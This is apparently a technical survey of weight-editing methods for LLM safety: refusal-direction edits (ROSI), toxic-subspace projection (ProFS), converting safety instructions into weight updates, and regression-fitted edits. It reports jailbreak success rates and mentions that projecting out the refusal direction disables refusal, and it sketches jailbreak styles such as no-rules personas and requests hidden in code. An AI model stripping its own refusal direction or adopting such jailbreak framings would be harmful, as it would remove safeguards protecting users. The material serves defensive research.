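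The rates in the table can be used to estimate roughly whether ROSI improves discrimination or only makes models readier to refuse. Signal detection theory, which Gupta and Tanwisuth applied to system prompts, measures discrimination with d′ and readiness to refuse with c, which is lower when a model refuses more readily. In Qwen2.5 0.5B, c fell from about 0.4 to −0.5 while d′ rose only from 3.5 to 3.8, so the edit mainly made this model readier to refuse. In Yi, c fell from 0.9 to −0.3, but d′ also rose, from 3.5 to 4.6. The improvement in Yi's discrimination is only suggestive, because with rates this close to 0% and 100%, a handful of answers could shift both measures noticeably.

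General ability hardly changed. On six standard benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness, most models' average scores moved by less than half a point. The largest single drop was in Qwen2.5 0.5B, from 67.6 to 63.2 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, rose slightly in all nine models. Most of these benchmarks compare the model's probabilities for a few fixed answers, so they could miss a new tendency to open replies with an apology. The count of answered Alpaca instructions is a better measure of this.

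### How much depends on the direction and the layers

ROSI worked with little data. In Qwen2.5 3B, which refused 89.8% of harmful instructions before the edit, a direction computed from one pair of prompts raised the rate to 99.1%. Ten pairs gave 96.6%, 50 gave 99.5% and 100 gave 98.6%. Abu Shairah and colleagues conclude that the safety direction dominates the activation space, so that even one pair reveals it. But two prompts also differ in topic and wording, so the result might instead mean that the edit works even with a poorly estimated direction.

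Directions also transferred between languages. A direction computed from English prompts raised Yi's refusal of Arabic requests from 34.6% to 77.8%, while one computed from the same prompts in Arabic raised it only to 50.9%. The Arabic direction brought Yi's refusal of English requests to 100%. The model seems to have a shared representation of harm for both languages, with a clearer signal in English.

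Transfer between models is harder to explain. Qwen2.5 14B and 32B have residual streams of the same width, so Abu Shairah and colleagues could edit each model with the other's direction. The 14B model's attack success rate on WildJailbreak fell from 81.2% to 34.5% with the 32B model's direction, but only to 43.9% with its own. The 32B model's rate fell from 83.3% to 76.9% with the 14B model's direction and to 72.6% with its own. There is no obvious reason for two separately trained networks to use the same coordinates for refusal. Either these two share more structure than expected, or part of ROSI's effect doesn't depend on the exact direction. Repeating the edit with random directions of the same length would help distinguish these explanations. Ball and colleagues found that random vectors alone can stop a good share of jailbreaks.

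ROSI works without editing every layer. In Yi and Qwen2.5 3B, the researchers edited only a window of layers around the one that supplied the direction. Editing that layer alone raised refusal a little, and widening the window raised it further until the window covered about 30% to 40% of the layers, where refusal levelled off. With randomly chosen layers, average refusal rose similarly, but results varied widely between runs. In one run, Yi refused every harmful request after half of its layers were edited. Where the edit is made clearly matters, which is a reason for methods such as *Steer2Edit* that distribute a direction unevenly over components.

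### Models tuned to ignore safety

Abu Shairah and colleagues also tested ROSI on four Dolphin models, which their developers had fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. The models still refused some of these requests, but the researchers argue that the models' activations contain too little refusal signal to give a good refusal direction. They therefore put a system prompt before both the harmful and the harmless requests, telling the model to refuse anything harmful and to begin its refusals with "I am sorry" or "I can't". They computed the direction from the resulting activations and edited the weights, then removed the system prompt before testing.

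The system prompt's general effect cancels out because both sets of requests included the prompt. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests refused and the success rate of DAN attacks before and after the edit that used the system prompt.

| Dolphin model | Refused before edit | Refused after edit, direction found with system prompt | Refused after edit, direction found without it | DAN attack success |
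|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 23.5 | 46.0 | 18.4 | 90.3 → 65.7 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 50.0 | 86.0 | 33.6 | 90.3 → 44.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.8 | 100.0 | 88.9 | 90.3 → 82.3 |
| Mistral 24B | 64.4 | 92.0 | 47.8 | 80.7 → 64.3 |

The system prompt made a large difference. Without it, three of the four models refused less after the edit than before. In the Qwen model, activations for harmful and harmless requests separated when the prompt was present but overlapped heavily without it. Cao and colleagues found that the harm signal at the end of the request can survive fine-tuning, so a direction recorded there might not need a system prompt.

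The edited models still answered at least 99.4% of harmless instructions, and their benchmark scores barely changed. After the edit, Llama 3.1 8B refused every direct harmful request, but 82.3% of DAN attacks still succeeded, so testing only direct requests would have missed this vulnerability.

The order of editing and fine-tuning also matters. Abu Shairah and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 15,000 ordinary instructions with LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the original weights. Refusal of harmful requests fell from 99.8% to 82.7%. Applying ROSI afterwards raised the rate only to 85.5%, but applying it before the same fine-tuning kept the rate at 98.6%. This result comes from one model and one dataset, so it is weak evidence of how patches for fine-tuned models perform in general.

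### Removing a toxic subspace

The opposite of adding a direction is to project it out, which replaces W with

W′ = (I − ssᵀ)W

where I is the identity matrix. Whatever the block would have written along s becomes zero. With the matrix W and direction s of the earlier example, the output for the input (2, 1) changes from (2, 2) to (2, 0). Applied to the refusal direction, this edit disables refusal. Applied to a direction for harmful content, it can make a model safer.

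Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised Variant of DPO*, used projection to reduce toxic language such as insults and obscenities. Their method, ProFS (Projection Filter for Subspaces), removes several directions at once. It starts from pairs of toxic and non-toxic texts:

1. Record the activations for both texts in each pair at a given layer and subtract them. The differences form the rows of a matrix T₀.
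2. Average the non-toxic activations to get a vector μ, and remove the part of each row that lies along μ: T = T₀(I − μμᵀ/‖μ‖²).
3. Apply singular value decomposition (SVD) to T. This finds perpendicular directions v₁, v₂ and so on, in order of how much of the rows' total squared length lies along each.
4. Keep the first k directions and combine them into a projection matrix P = v₁v₁ᵀ + … + v_kv_kᵀ.
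5. Replace the MLP's write matrix with (I − P)W, and repeat the procedure for each later layer.

Uppaal and colleagues checked what the directions represent by finding the words that each one makes more likely. In GPT-2, these were obscenities for the first two directions and words about general topics, such as politics, for the third and fourth. For the vector μ, they were punctuation and common words, which the model needs in order to write at all.

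The second step matters because a low toxicity score can simply mean that the model no longer writes coherent sentences. Without this step, GPT-2's toxicity score fell to 9.9, far below the 26.8 with the full method. But perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 29.7 to 94.9, and the model produced nonsense. With the second step, perplexity rose only to 32.5.

ProFS lowered toxicity more than direct preference optimisation (DPO) in four of the five models tested, which had 355 million to 7 billion parameters. DPO is a form of gradient training that makes the preferred text in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. DPO used 2,000 pairs and ProFS used 500. In GPT-2, toxicity fell from 48.0 to 26.8 with ProFS and to 36.4 with DPO. DPO did better only in a Mistral model that already had instruction training, where it reached 24.0 and ProFS reached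 26.0. Neither method lowered toxicity much in OPT.

ProFS also tolerated wrong labels. When the researchers swapped the toxic and non-toxic texts in up to half of the pairs, DPO got worse but ProFS hardly changed. Swapping a pair turns its difference t into −t, but SVD depends on the rows only through the sum of the products ttᵀ, which stays the same. A difference of means would shrink toward zero if half of the labels were wrong. However, SVD finds a line without identifying which end of it is toxic. An engineer can remove a direction without knowing this, but would still need reliable labels to choose the sign when adding one.

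Uppaal and colleagues also applied ProFS and DPO to Mistral 7B using 500 examples from a broader preference dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. A GPT-4o mini judge preferred the ProFS model's answers to the original model's 78.2% of the time, compared with 74.1% for DPO. This shows that projection can work for preferences beyond toxicity, but the test did not measure refusal.

### Why ProFS might resemble DPO

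Uppaal and colleagues argue that ProFS approximates a single step of DPO with less noise. They assume that the activations for a toxic text and its non-toxic partner are sums of a few parts:

x⁺ = a⁺μ + toxic part + context + noise⁺

x⁻ = a⁻μ + context + noise⁻

Here a⁺ and a⁻ measure how much of μ each text contains. Subtracting x⁻ from x⁺ cancels the shared context, and the second step of ProFS removes what is left of μ. Each row of T then contains a toxic part and some noise. The toxic parts lie in the same few directions in every row, while the noise varies in direction from row to row, so SVD can largely separate them.

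For DPO, they consider a simplified model in which a single matrix W connects activations to the probabilities of the next token. The first training step then changes W in proportion to the average over all pairs of

w⁺(x⁺)ᵀ − w⁻(x⁻)ᵀ

where w⁺ and w⁻ are the output vectors of the next tokens in the two texts. When these tokens are the same, the expression contains the difference x⁺ − x⁻, with the same toxic part and noise that ProFS starts from. DPO reduces the noise only by averaging over many pairs, while SVD filters it out directly, which would explain why ProFS needs less data.

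Measurements on GPT-2 gave the theory some support. The share of DPO's first-step gradient that lay in the toxic subspace was larger than for a random matrix, and it grew in later layers and with more training pairs. However, the theory covers only the first of many steps. In the simplified model, the activation difference also affects which inputs W responds to, whereas ProFS changes which outputs W can produce. The argument therefore shows that DPO and ProFS use the same signal, but not that they make the same edit.

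Yang, Sondej and colleagues later examined four models in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* and found that toxic neurons accounted for only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect, with the rest coming from small shifts across all the MLP neurons. This is compatible with ProFS, because a projection changes the output of every neuron that writes along the removed directions. *REPO* (2026), which proposes a different detoxification method, reports that harmful directions can still be read from a model's activations after DPO and similar training, and that adversarial prompts and further training can bring the harmful behaviour back. Matching DPO is therefore a low standard for a safety edit that is meant to be permanent.

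### When a weight edit equals steering

An edit from November 2026 shows especially clearly how weight edits relate to steering, although it concerned mathematics. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra improve a small open model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, without gradient training. The small model often repeated itself until it ran out of tokens. After Astra changed 0.016% of its weights, the small model's score on the MATH-500 benchmark rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. The edit removed an obstacle more than it added ability. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) reports that the unedited model scores 44% to 52% with its long-form reasoning switched off.

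Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, worked out what the edit does. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, one of each pair reasoning productively and the other going in circles, and used the difference of means to find a loop direction u. It then changed selected columns of the MLP's write matrix in two layers. Every change was a multiple of u, so the whole edit has the form

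ΔW = u vᵀ

where v holds one number per column. For each token, this adds (v·z)u to the residual stream. ZhiW (2026), in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, reaches the same conclusion: the edit is activation steering along a fixed direction, with a strength that depends linearly on the current activations.

Any rank-one edit to the write matrix is equivalent to steering along a single direction with a strength that is linear in z, the matrix's input, and any such steering can be written as a rank-one edit. The edits in this section therefore differ only in how they set the strength, except for ProFS, which removes several directions together.

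| Edit | Extra output for input z | What sets the strength |
|---|---|---|
| Constant shift | αs | Nothing, it is the same for every input |
| ROSI | α(w̄·z)s | The average entry of the block's output |
| Projecting out s | −(s·Wz)s | How much the block writes along s |
| Astra's edit | (v·z)u | How much the chosen columns write along u |

Astra set each entry of v to −α times the corresponding column's component along u. Setting α = 1 removes that component, as a projection does. Astra's final value was α = 6, which reverses the component, so columns that pushed more strongly toward looping before the edit now push more strongly away from it.

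Barry chose v more systematically, requiring a strong push on tokens inside a loop and almost none on tokens of productive reasoning, while changing as few columns as possible. These conditions form a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. With Astra's direction, Barry's edit scored 51.7% on MATH-500, compared with 50.9% for Astra's own edit in the same test, and changed about an eighth as many weights. ZhiW also improved on Astra's edit by training the vector that sets the strength.

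For safety edits, this suggests replacing ROSI's w̄ with a vector v chosen so that v·z is large and positive on harmful requests and near zero on harmless ones. The edit would still have no threshold, but it would affect harmful requests more strongly, as far as a linear function can separate them from harmless ones. Barry's experiments covered only loops, so it is not known whether this would work for refusal.

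The equivalence also means that a rank-one edit can do no more than steering of this kind. Weight changes that spread over many directions may do more. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model once toward a behaviour and once toward its opposite, then subtracting one set of weight changes from the other. Adding the difference to the model's weights often controlled behaviour on unfamiliar prompts better than activation steering did, but it requires gradient training.

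Input-dependent strength adds a risk, because a stronger push along a direction may not produce more of the same behaviour. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single steering vector that produced four different behaviours at four different strengths. Hewitt was deliberately looking for such a vector, and a difference of means may well behave more consistently. Still, an engineer using ROSI can record α(w̄·z) on a wide range of prompts and check that the model behaves sensibly at the weakest, average and strongest pushes.

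## Turning a safety instruction into a weight change

The edits described so far push activations along a direction the engineer chose in advance. An engineer can also start from an instruction that makes the model refuse, such as one telling it to decline dangerous requests, and compute a weight change that has the same effect without the instruction.

### From an instruction to a formula

An MLP block processes each token separately, so within a layer an instruction can affect the current token only through attention. Suppose the vector entering the MLP is a without the safety instruction and a′ with it. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) showed that a slight change to the MLP's weights can make it produce from a the same output that the original weights produce from a′.

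The matrix to change is the first one in the MLP, which multiplies the incoming vector. It can be called the read matrix, to distinguish it from the write matrix at the end of the block. With W for the read matrix, the edit has to satisfy

(W + ΔW)a = Wa′

Subtracting Wa from both sides leaves

ΔW a = W(a′ − a)

where a′ − a is the activation difference for one pair of prompts. Many matrices meet this condition, because it only restricts what ΔW does to a single input. Dherin and colleagues choose the smallest one, measured by the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

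The smallest solution can be found one row at a time. The condition gives each row of ΔW a required dot product with a. The shortest vector with that dot product points along a, since any part perpendicular to a would add length without changing the dot product. Every row is therefore a multiple of a, and the condition determines which multiple:

ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / (a·a)

This is a rank-one update. For any other input x, it adds

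ΔW x = [(a·x) / (a·a)] W(a′ − a)

The model scales the shift W(a′ − a) by the cosine similarity between x and a, multiplied by the ratio of x's length to a's. It therefore applies the full shift when x equals a.

### A worked example

Let W be the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 2, as in the earlier example. Suppose a harmful request gives a = (2, 1) without the safety instruction and a′ = (1, 2) with it. Then a′ − a = (−1, 1), the full shift W(a′ − a) is (−1, 2), and a·a = 5, so the rows of ΔW are (−0.4, −0.2) and (0.8, 0.4).

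| Input | Original output | Fraction of the shift | Edited output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1), the harmful request | (2, 2) | 100% | (1, 4) |
| (1, −2), perpendicular to a | (1, −4) | 0% | (1, −4) |
| (2, 0), a harmless request | (2, 0) | 80% | (1.2, 1.6) |

The edited model processes the first request exactly as if the instruction were there, since Wa′ is also (1, 4). The second row shows how the edit can fail to generalise, because it would have no effect if (1, −2) came from another harmful request with different wording. The third row shows how the edit can cause over-refusal. The harmless request gets 80% of the shift because its activation resembles a, and the formula doesn't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

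Both problems can occur in the same model. Prompts in the same language and chat template probably have similar activations, whatever they ask for. A harmless prompt whose activation vector is similar in length to *a* and has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with it would get about 90% of the shift.

The smallest edit is therefore not necessarily the one with the fewest side effects. Dherin and colleagues show that every rank-one solution has the form

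ΔW = W(a′ − a)wᵀ / (w·a)

for some vector w that is not perpendicular to a. Setting w = a gives the smallest edit. In the example, w = (0, 1) still gives the harmful request the full shift but leaves the harmless request (2, 0) alone, because w is perpendicular to it. This edit has a norm of about 2.2 instead of 1, and it changes the input (1, −2) by twice the shift in the wrong direction. An engineer can spare known harmless inputs this way, but unfamiliar inputs may then change more.

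### Where the equivalence ends

The formula reproduces the instruction's effect on the read matrix for only one token in one block, so reproducing the instruction's effect on the whole model takes further changes.

The first complication is the skip connection, which carries the residual stream around the MLP. The instruction also changes the vector on this path. If we ignore the rescaling that most models apply before each block, editing only the read matrix leaves the residual stream short by a′ − a. Dherin and colleagues add this difference to the bias at the end of the MLP, which makes it a constant shift like the one in the previous section.

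For models without such a bias, Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, worked out replacements. In Llama models, they change the write matrix by

(a′ − a)zᵀ / (z·z)

where z is the vector that the write matrix multiplies. For this token, the change adds exactly a′ − a to the residual stream. For other tokens it adds a multiple of a′ − a that depends linearly on z, so this part of the edit belongs to the same family as the rank-one edits in the previous section. Gemma models also rescale the MLP's output with a learned scale for each entry. Goldwaser and colleagues can adjust these scales instead, but this means dividing by the entries of the output, and the result is unstable when an entry is close to zero.

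Later layers need their own updates, because the instruction affects attention in every layer. Goldwaser and colleagues first run the model with the instruction and record each layer's output. They then run it without the instruction and edit the layers one at a time, in order, so that each reproduces its recorded output. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) derives similar updates for standard transformer blocks with biases, at any depth and any token position. Innocenti and Achour confirm the formulas on a five-layer transformer trained on linear regression, a much simpler task than language.

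The hardest limit to remove is that each token needs a different edit, since a and a′ change from token to token. Goldwaser and colleagues recomputed all the updates for every new token in their tests. In one test, they asked Gemma 3 1B for a one-sentence weather forecast for Mars from a slightly annoyed robot. At 32-bit precision, the edited model without the prompt chose the same tokens as the original model with the prompt. With a common 16-bit number format, the two models agreed on 87.5% of tokens, and a more stable version of the formula raised this to 100%. The equivalence therefore holds in a real language model, but this procedure has no practical advantage over a prompt, because computing the edited weights requires running the model with the prompt.

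The equivalence also does little to explain how models follow instructions. Dherin and colleagues stress that the model never computes ΔW. They write the successive updates from a growing prompt as steps of gradient descent, but point out that any sequence of additive updates can be written this way. Their stronger evidence comes from linear regression. The updates implied by the examples in a prompt reduced errors much as fine-tuning on those examples did, and pointed in similar directions, but this does not establish that a safety instruction works like safety training.

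### Thought vectors and thought matrices

A permanent edit uses one set of weights for every token, so it can only approximate the instruction. Dherin and colleagues first tried this in a one-layer regression model, fitting a single matrix to the updates for 1 to 100 inputs. With few inputs, the matrix worked well for those inputs and poorly for new ones, but the gap narrowed as they added more inputs.

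Mazzawi and colleagues developed this idea into a method for language models. They replace the token-by-token updates with two reusable parts, a thought vector and a thought matrix. The thought vector is the average of a′ − a over many tokens and accounts for the skip connection. The thought matrix changes the read matrix. They fit it by linear regression so that ΔW a = W(a′ − a) holds as closely as possible across all the tokens.

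The method works as follows:

1. Run the original model on a batch of examples with the instruction, and record the activations at every layer.
2. Run the current edited model on the same examples without the instruction.
3. At each layer, compute the thought vector and thought matrix from the differences between the two runs.
4. Add a chosen fraction of each to the weights, and repeat with more examples.

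Each example includes both the question and the answer, so both runs process the same tokens. The researchers call the fraction in step 4 a learning rate, but they solve a regression at each step instead of training with gradients. Gemma has no bias to hold the thought vector, so they build the vector into the write matrix. The result is an ordinary set of modified weights.

Mazzawi and colleagues tested the method on Gemma 3 1B. They computed each edit from 10 examples for the arithmetic and translation tasks, and from 5 examples for the capitals task. The table gives scores in percent.

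| Task | Original model with instruction | Edited model without instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Add or multiply three one-digit numbers | 100 | 100 |
| Translate French words into English | 97.4 | 92.7 |
| Translate Spanish words into English | 98.4 | 95.0 |
| Name capitals | 79.0 | 47.6 |
| Look up values in a made-up dictionary of 8 entries | 100 | 99 |
| Look up values in a made-up dictionary of 32 entries | 100 | 91 |

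The translation scores measure similarity in meaning, and the others measure accuracy. The arithmetic result is slightly overstated because it is the best score over ten steps on small test sets of 20 problems. Still, the edited model did many of these tasks nearly as well as a model given the instruction, though the large drop for capitals shows that this does not happen with every instruction.

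In the test closest to safety, the model had to rewrite toxic sentences politely without changing their meaning. One step with 10 examples was enough to cut the toxicity score from 90.5% for the original sentences to 6.2% for the edited model's versions. The original model scored 6.7% when given the instruction. The edited model's versions kept somewhat less of the meaning, with a similarity score of 62, compared with 68 for the instructed model. Rewriting offensive text is a different skill from recognising a harmful request and refusing it.

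Rewording the questions caused the biggest problem. Mazzawi and colleagues computed the dictionary edits with a few ways of asking for a value, such as "the value of" an entry "is", and then tested other ways, such as asking what the dictionary stored under a key. Accuracy fell from 100% to 83% for 4 entries, from 98% to 53% for 16 and from 91% to 43% for 32. They attribute the drop to overfitting. This is a serious concern for safety edits, because a jailbreak prompt rewords a harmful request.

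The experiments did not test refusals or jailbreaks. They measured only the task in the instruction, so they do not show whether a model edited to translate single words could still handle other requests. For a safety instruction, the equivalent side effect would be over-refusal.

Refusal may be easier to store than some of these tasks in that the edit might only need to be accurate for the first few tokens of the answer, whereas an edit that stores a dictionary has to be accurate for every entry. A model that begins its answer with an apology will probably go on to refuse.

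### The Safety Operator

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2026), in *The Safety Operator*, used the one-token formula for a different purpose, which was to measure and tune the influence of a safety instruction. They separate W from the rest of the edit:

W + ΔW = WS, where S = I + (a′ − a)aᵀ / (a·a)

S is the Safety Operator. It turns a into a′ before the read matrix is applied, and it leaves any vector perpendicular to a unchanged. It multiplies the difference a′ − a by

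λ = (a′·a) / (a·a)

An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix scales a vector without otherwise changing it. Here, the eigenvalue λ equals the cosine similarity between a and a′ times the ratio of the length of a′ to the length of a. In the worked example, λ = 4/5 = 0.8.

Dherin and colleagues interpret λ as the strength of the instruction, with 1 meaning that it has no effect. They want λ to be large for harmful requests and close to 1 for harmless ones, so they minimise the contrastive loss

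L = −(average of λ² over harmful requests) + ρ × (average of (1 − λ²)² over harmless requests)

The number ρ sets how much weight harmless requests get. The researchers compute λ at the last token before the answer and average the loss over a range of layers. They call this spectral optimisation because a matrix's eigenvalues are called its spectrum.

One weakness of λ as a measure of influence is that it equals exactly 1 whenever a′ − a is perpendicular to a, however large the difference. The researchers acknowledge this but say that a and a′ are closely aligned in practice, with a cosine similarity above 0.9. But at a similarity of 0.9 and with λ = 1, the instruction still moves the activation by 48% of its original length. The case for λ therefore depends on whether optimising it improves the model's behaviour.

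#### What the researchers optimised

The weights stay frozen while the researchers compute S and λ by formula and then search for a better instruction. They start from one sentence asking the model to be helpful, honest and harmless and to refuse dangerous requests, and improve it in four ways. The first uses gradient descent to adjust the embeddings of the whole instruction, which are the vectors the model looks up for its tokens. The resulting vectors do not correspond to any text. The second keeps the sentence and trains ten extra embeddings after it. The other two search for a suffix made of real tokens, one without restrictions and the other with a preference for readable English.

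They used 300 pairs of harmful and harmless requests, 100 from the benchmark JailbreakBench and 200 written by an AI model. They used a third of the pairs for optimisation, a third for selecting promising candidates and a third for testing. The harmful requests were short and direct, so attack success here means compliance with plain harmful requests, not with jailbreak prompts. The table shows the result the researchers highlighted for each method, in percentages, for Gemma 3 1B on the test requests.

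| Instruction | Attack success | Over-refusal | Candidates that improved both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.5 | 11.6 | |
| Original sentence | 13.8 | 19.6 | |
| All embeddings optimised | 10.0 | 15.6 | 10 of 11 |
| Sentence plus optimised embeddings | 9.1 | 20.9 | 0 of 10 |
| Sentence plus unrestricted suffix | 11.0 | 16.0 | 10 of 11 |
| Sentence plus readable suffix | 10.9 | 18.8 | 31 of 65 |

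Optimising λ changed behaviour in the expected way. With ρ at 5 or below, attack success could fall under 2%, but over-refusal rose above 50%. With ρ at 1,000 or more, the model behaved much as it did with the original sentence. At values in between, three of the four methods produced instructions that lowered both rates.

The gains are modest. The best candidates lowered attack success by three to five percentage points, and the readable suffix's small reduction in over-refusal could easily be due to chance. The researchers picked the best candidates using the test results, which makes those candidates look slightly better than they are. The confidence intervals account for random variation in the model's answers but not for the choice of test requests.

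An older method from Zheng and colleagues did at least as well in the same test. It optimises the embeddings of a safety prompt using classifiers fitted to the model's activations. Its best result lowered attack success to 8.9% and over-refusal to 10.7%. However, only 88 of its 137 promising candidates still improved both rates on the test requests. The candidates found with λ were more reliable, but there were only 11 of them, so the comparison is uncertain.

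Results on other benchmarks were mixed. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, all 11 candidates with fully optimised embeddings had lower attack success than the original sentence (a median of 11.9%, compared with 16.0%). On XSTest, which includes harmless requests with alarming words, the same candidates raised over-refusal from 44.1% to a median of 52.9%. Only 6 of the 97 candidates from the four methods improved both rates there, and all 6 used suffixes of real tokens. An instruction can therefore distinguish harmful from harmless requests better in one dataset and worse in another.

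The approach also worked in Gemma 3 4B, where 380 of 606 candidates with optimised embeddings did at least as well as the original sentence on both rates. Attack success in that model was already only 2.4%, or about 12 successes in 500 answers, so the test could hardly detect a further reduction. With a longer instruction of 275 words in the 1B model, 6 of the 8 candidates tested with fully optimised embeddings raised over-refusal by 17 to 45 percentage points. Optimising about 380 token embeddings probably let the method overfit to its particular requests.

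#### What ends up in the weights

The three methods in this section use nearly the same formula but produce different things.

| Method | Computed by formula | Optimised | Where the result is stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-token update | The weight change | Nothing | In temporary weights, recomputed for each token |
| Thought patching | The thought vector and matrix | Nothing by gradient training | Permanently in the weights |
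| Safety Operator | S and λ | The instruction or its suffix | In the prompt |

An engineer could combine the last two by optimising an instruction with the contrastive loss and then storing it with thought patching. If the instruction hardly changed the activations for harmless requests, the regression could include those requests with a target close to zero. Dherin and colleagues mention that the weights could be optimised directly but did not try it, and Mazzawi and colleagues did not store a safety instruction.

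### Pairing jailbreak prompts with safety-guided prompts

The formula works for any two activations, so *a* could come from a successful jailbreak prompt and *a′* from a safety-guided prompt with the same harmful request. The edit would then make the model process the jailbreak prompt as if it were the safety-guided one. No published method appears to compute a weight edit from exactly this pair.

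*Jailbreak Antidote* (2024) is a related method that steers activations along a safety direction computed at the last token. In plots of deeper-layer activations, jailbreak prompts fall between the harmless and harmful clusters. These plots are only suggestive, because they use t-SNE, which reduces thousands of dimensions to two and can distort distances. But if jailbreak prompts do lie close to harmless ones, an edit that responds to *a* will also affect many harmless requests.

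An engineer can build the pair in two ways:

- **Keep the jailbreak and add the safety instruction.** The two prompts then differ only in the instruction, which is the case that the theory covers. The edit can only reproduce what the instruction achieves, so the engineer should keep only the pairs in which adding the instruction made the model refuse.
- **Replace the jailbreak with the safety instruction.** The target then comes from a plainly worded request, which the model is more likely to refuse. But a′ − a now also includes the removal of the jailbreak's persona or scenario, so the edit may suppress ordinary roleplay or fiction.

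An edit based on one such pair can affect harmless prompts and miss other jailbreaks. In the worked example, let (2, 1) be the activation for a jailbreak that tells the model to play a character with no rules. A harmless roleplay prompt with the activation (2, 0) would get 80% of the shift toward refusal, because it shares the persona. A jailbreak that hides its request in program code might have the activation (1, −2) and get none of the shift. Before changing any weights, an engineer can compute this fraction, (a·x)/(a·a), for a range of other jailbreaks and harmless prompts. If it is as high for the harmless roleplay prompts as for the jailbreaks, the smallest edit will push both toward refusal equally.

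## Fitting one update to many harmful prompts

An edit computed from one pair of prompts affects other prompts only to the extent that their activations resemble those it was computed from. With a few hundred harmful prompts, an engineer can instead look for a single ΔW that produces the desired shift on all of them. This is a linear regression problem with a closed-form solution.

### The regression

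Let a₁, …, aₙ be the vectors that enter the matrix W for n harmful prompts, and let d₁, …, dₙ be the changes in output that the engineer wants. Write the inputs side by side as the columns of a matrix A, and the desired shifts as the columns of a matrix D. A perfect edit would satisfy ΔW A = D. If there are more prompts than entries in an activation, usually no matrix does this exactly. If there are fewer, many matrices do. Ridge regression covers both cases by minimising

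‖ΔW A − D‖² + λ‖ΔW‖²

The first term is the total squared error over the prompts. The second penalises large edits, and λ sets how heavily. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to ΔW is zero:

2(ΔW A − D)Aᵀ + 2λΔW = 0

Collecting the terms that contain ΔW gives

ΔW(AAᵀ + λI) = DAᵀ

ΔW = DAᵀ(AAᵀ + λI)⁻¹

With one prompt, the update reduces to daᵀ/(a·a + λ), the single-pair formula with λ added to the denominator. With many prompts, the shift for a new input is a weighted sum of the fitted shifts d₁, …, dₙ, with weights that depend on how the new input relates to the fitted ones.

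One purpose of the ridge term λI is to make the formula usable when AAᵀ has no inverse. Mazzawi and colleagues prove that the problem without the ridge term has a unique solution only if the inputs span the whole activation space. *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation* (2025) gives the example of a matrix whose inputs have 6,400 entries, which needs at least 6,400 independent input vectors. A few hundred prompts with one recorded token each provide far too few, but adding λI with any positive λ makes the inverse exist.

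The ridge term also limits overfitting. If the fitting activations hardly vary along some direction, AAᵀ may have an eigenvalue of only 0.01 there. The inverse then multiplies any component along that direction by 100, even if it is an accident of wording. With λ = 1, the factor drops to about 1. Mazzawi and colleagues suspected that a better choice of λ would help with their largest failure, the loss of accuracy on reworded questions.

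### Protecting harmless inputs

Harmful prompts alone give the regression no information about what to leave unchanged, so the edit also shifts harmless prompts with similar activations. To prevent this, the engineer can put harmless activations into a second matrix B and penalise any change to their outputs:

‖ΔW A − D‖² + γ‖ΔW B‖² + λ‖ΔW‖²

ΔW = DAᵀ(AAᵀ + γBBᵀ + λI)⁻¹

This amounts to adding the harmless prompts to the regression with a desired shift of zero and a weight of γ.

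In the earlier example, the edit had to shift the harmful input (2, 1) by (−1, 2). If it must also leave the harmless input (2, 0) unchanged, the only solution is the matrix with rows (0, −1) and (0, 2), which is the larger of the two edits compared in that example.

The edit pushes the unseen input (1, −2) in the wrong direction at double strength. If this input came from another jailbreak, the edit would make the model less likely to refuse it. The table shows the share of the shift each input receives, including with a larger ridge term.

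| Edit | Harmful (2, 1) | Harmless (2, 0) | Unseen (1, −2) | Norm of ΔW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection, λ near 0 | 100% | 80% | 0% | 1.0 |
| γ = 1, λ near 0 | 100% | 0% | −200% | 2.2 |
| γ = 1, λ = 0.1 | 92% | 8% | −163% | 1.9 |
| γ = 1, λ = 1 | 64% | 29% | −57% | 0.9 |

The harmless input lies along the first axis, so the protected edit can use only the second entry of each input. That entry is small in the harmful input (2, 1), so the edit has to amplify it. This damages the unseen input (1, −2), where the same entry is large and negative. A larger λ reduces the damage but also weakens the edit on the harmful input.

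Protecting one input can therefore make the edit generalise worse to another. Real activations have thousands of entries, so there is more room to avoid such conflicts, but every independent harmless input removes a direction the edit could have used. If only a small part of the harmful activations lies in the remaining directions, the edit must amplify that part strongly. A sharp rise in the norm of ΔW after adding harmless prompts is a warning sign that an engineer can check for before running the model.

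### Limiting the rank

Even with both penalties, ΔW has a free parameter for every weight in the matrix, often millions, all fitted to only a few hundred prompts. Limiting its rank to r restricts every shift it adds to a combination of at most r fixed directions. If refusal depends on a few directions, this limit mostly discards noise.

Simply cutting down the finished matrix is not optimal, because errors matter more along directions that activations often take. Let M be the solution without a rank limit, and write Q for the matrix AAᵀ + γBBᵀ + λI. Any such matrix can be factored as Q = LLᵀ, and the quantity to minimise then becomes

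‖(ΔW − M)L‖² + a constant

The best edit of rank r therefore comes from taking the singular value decomposition of ML, keeping its r largest components and multiplying the result by L⁻¹.

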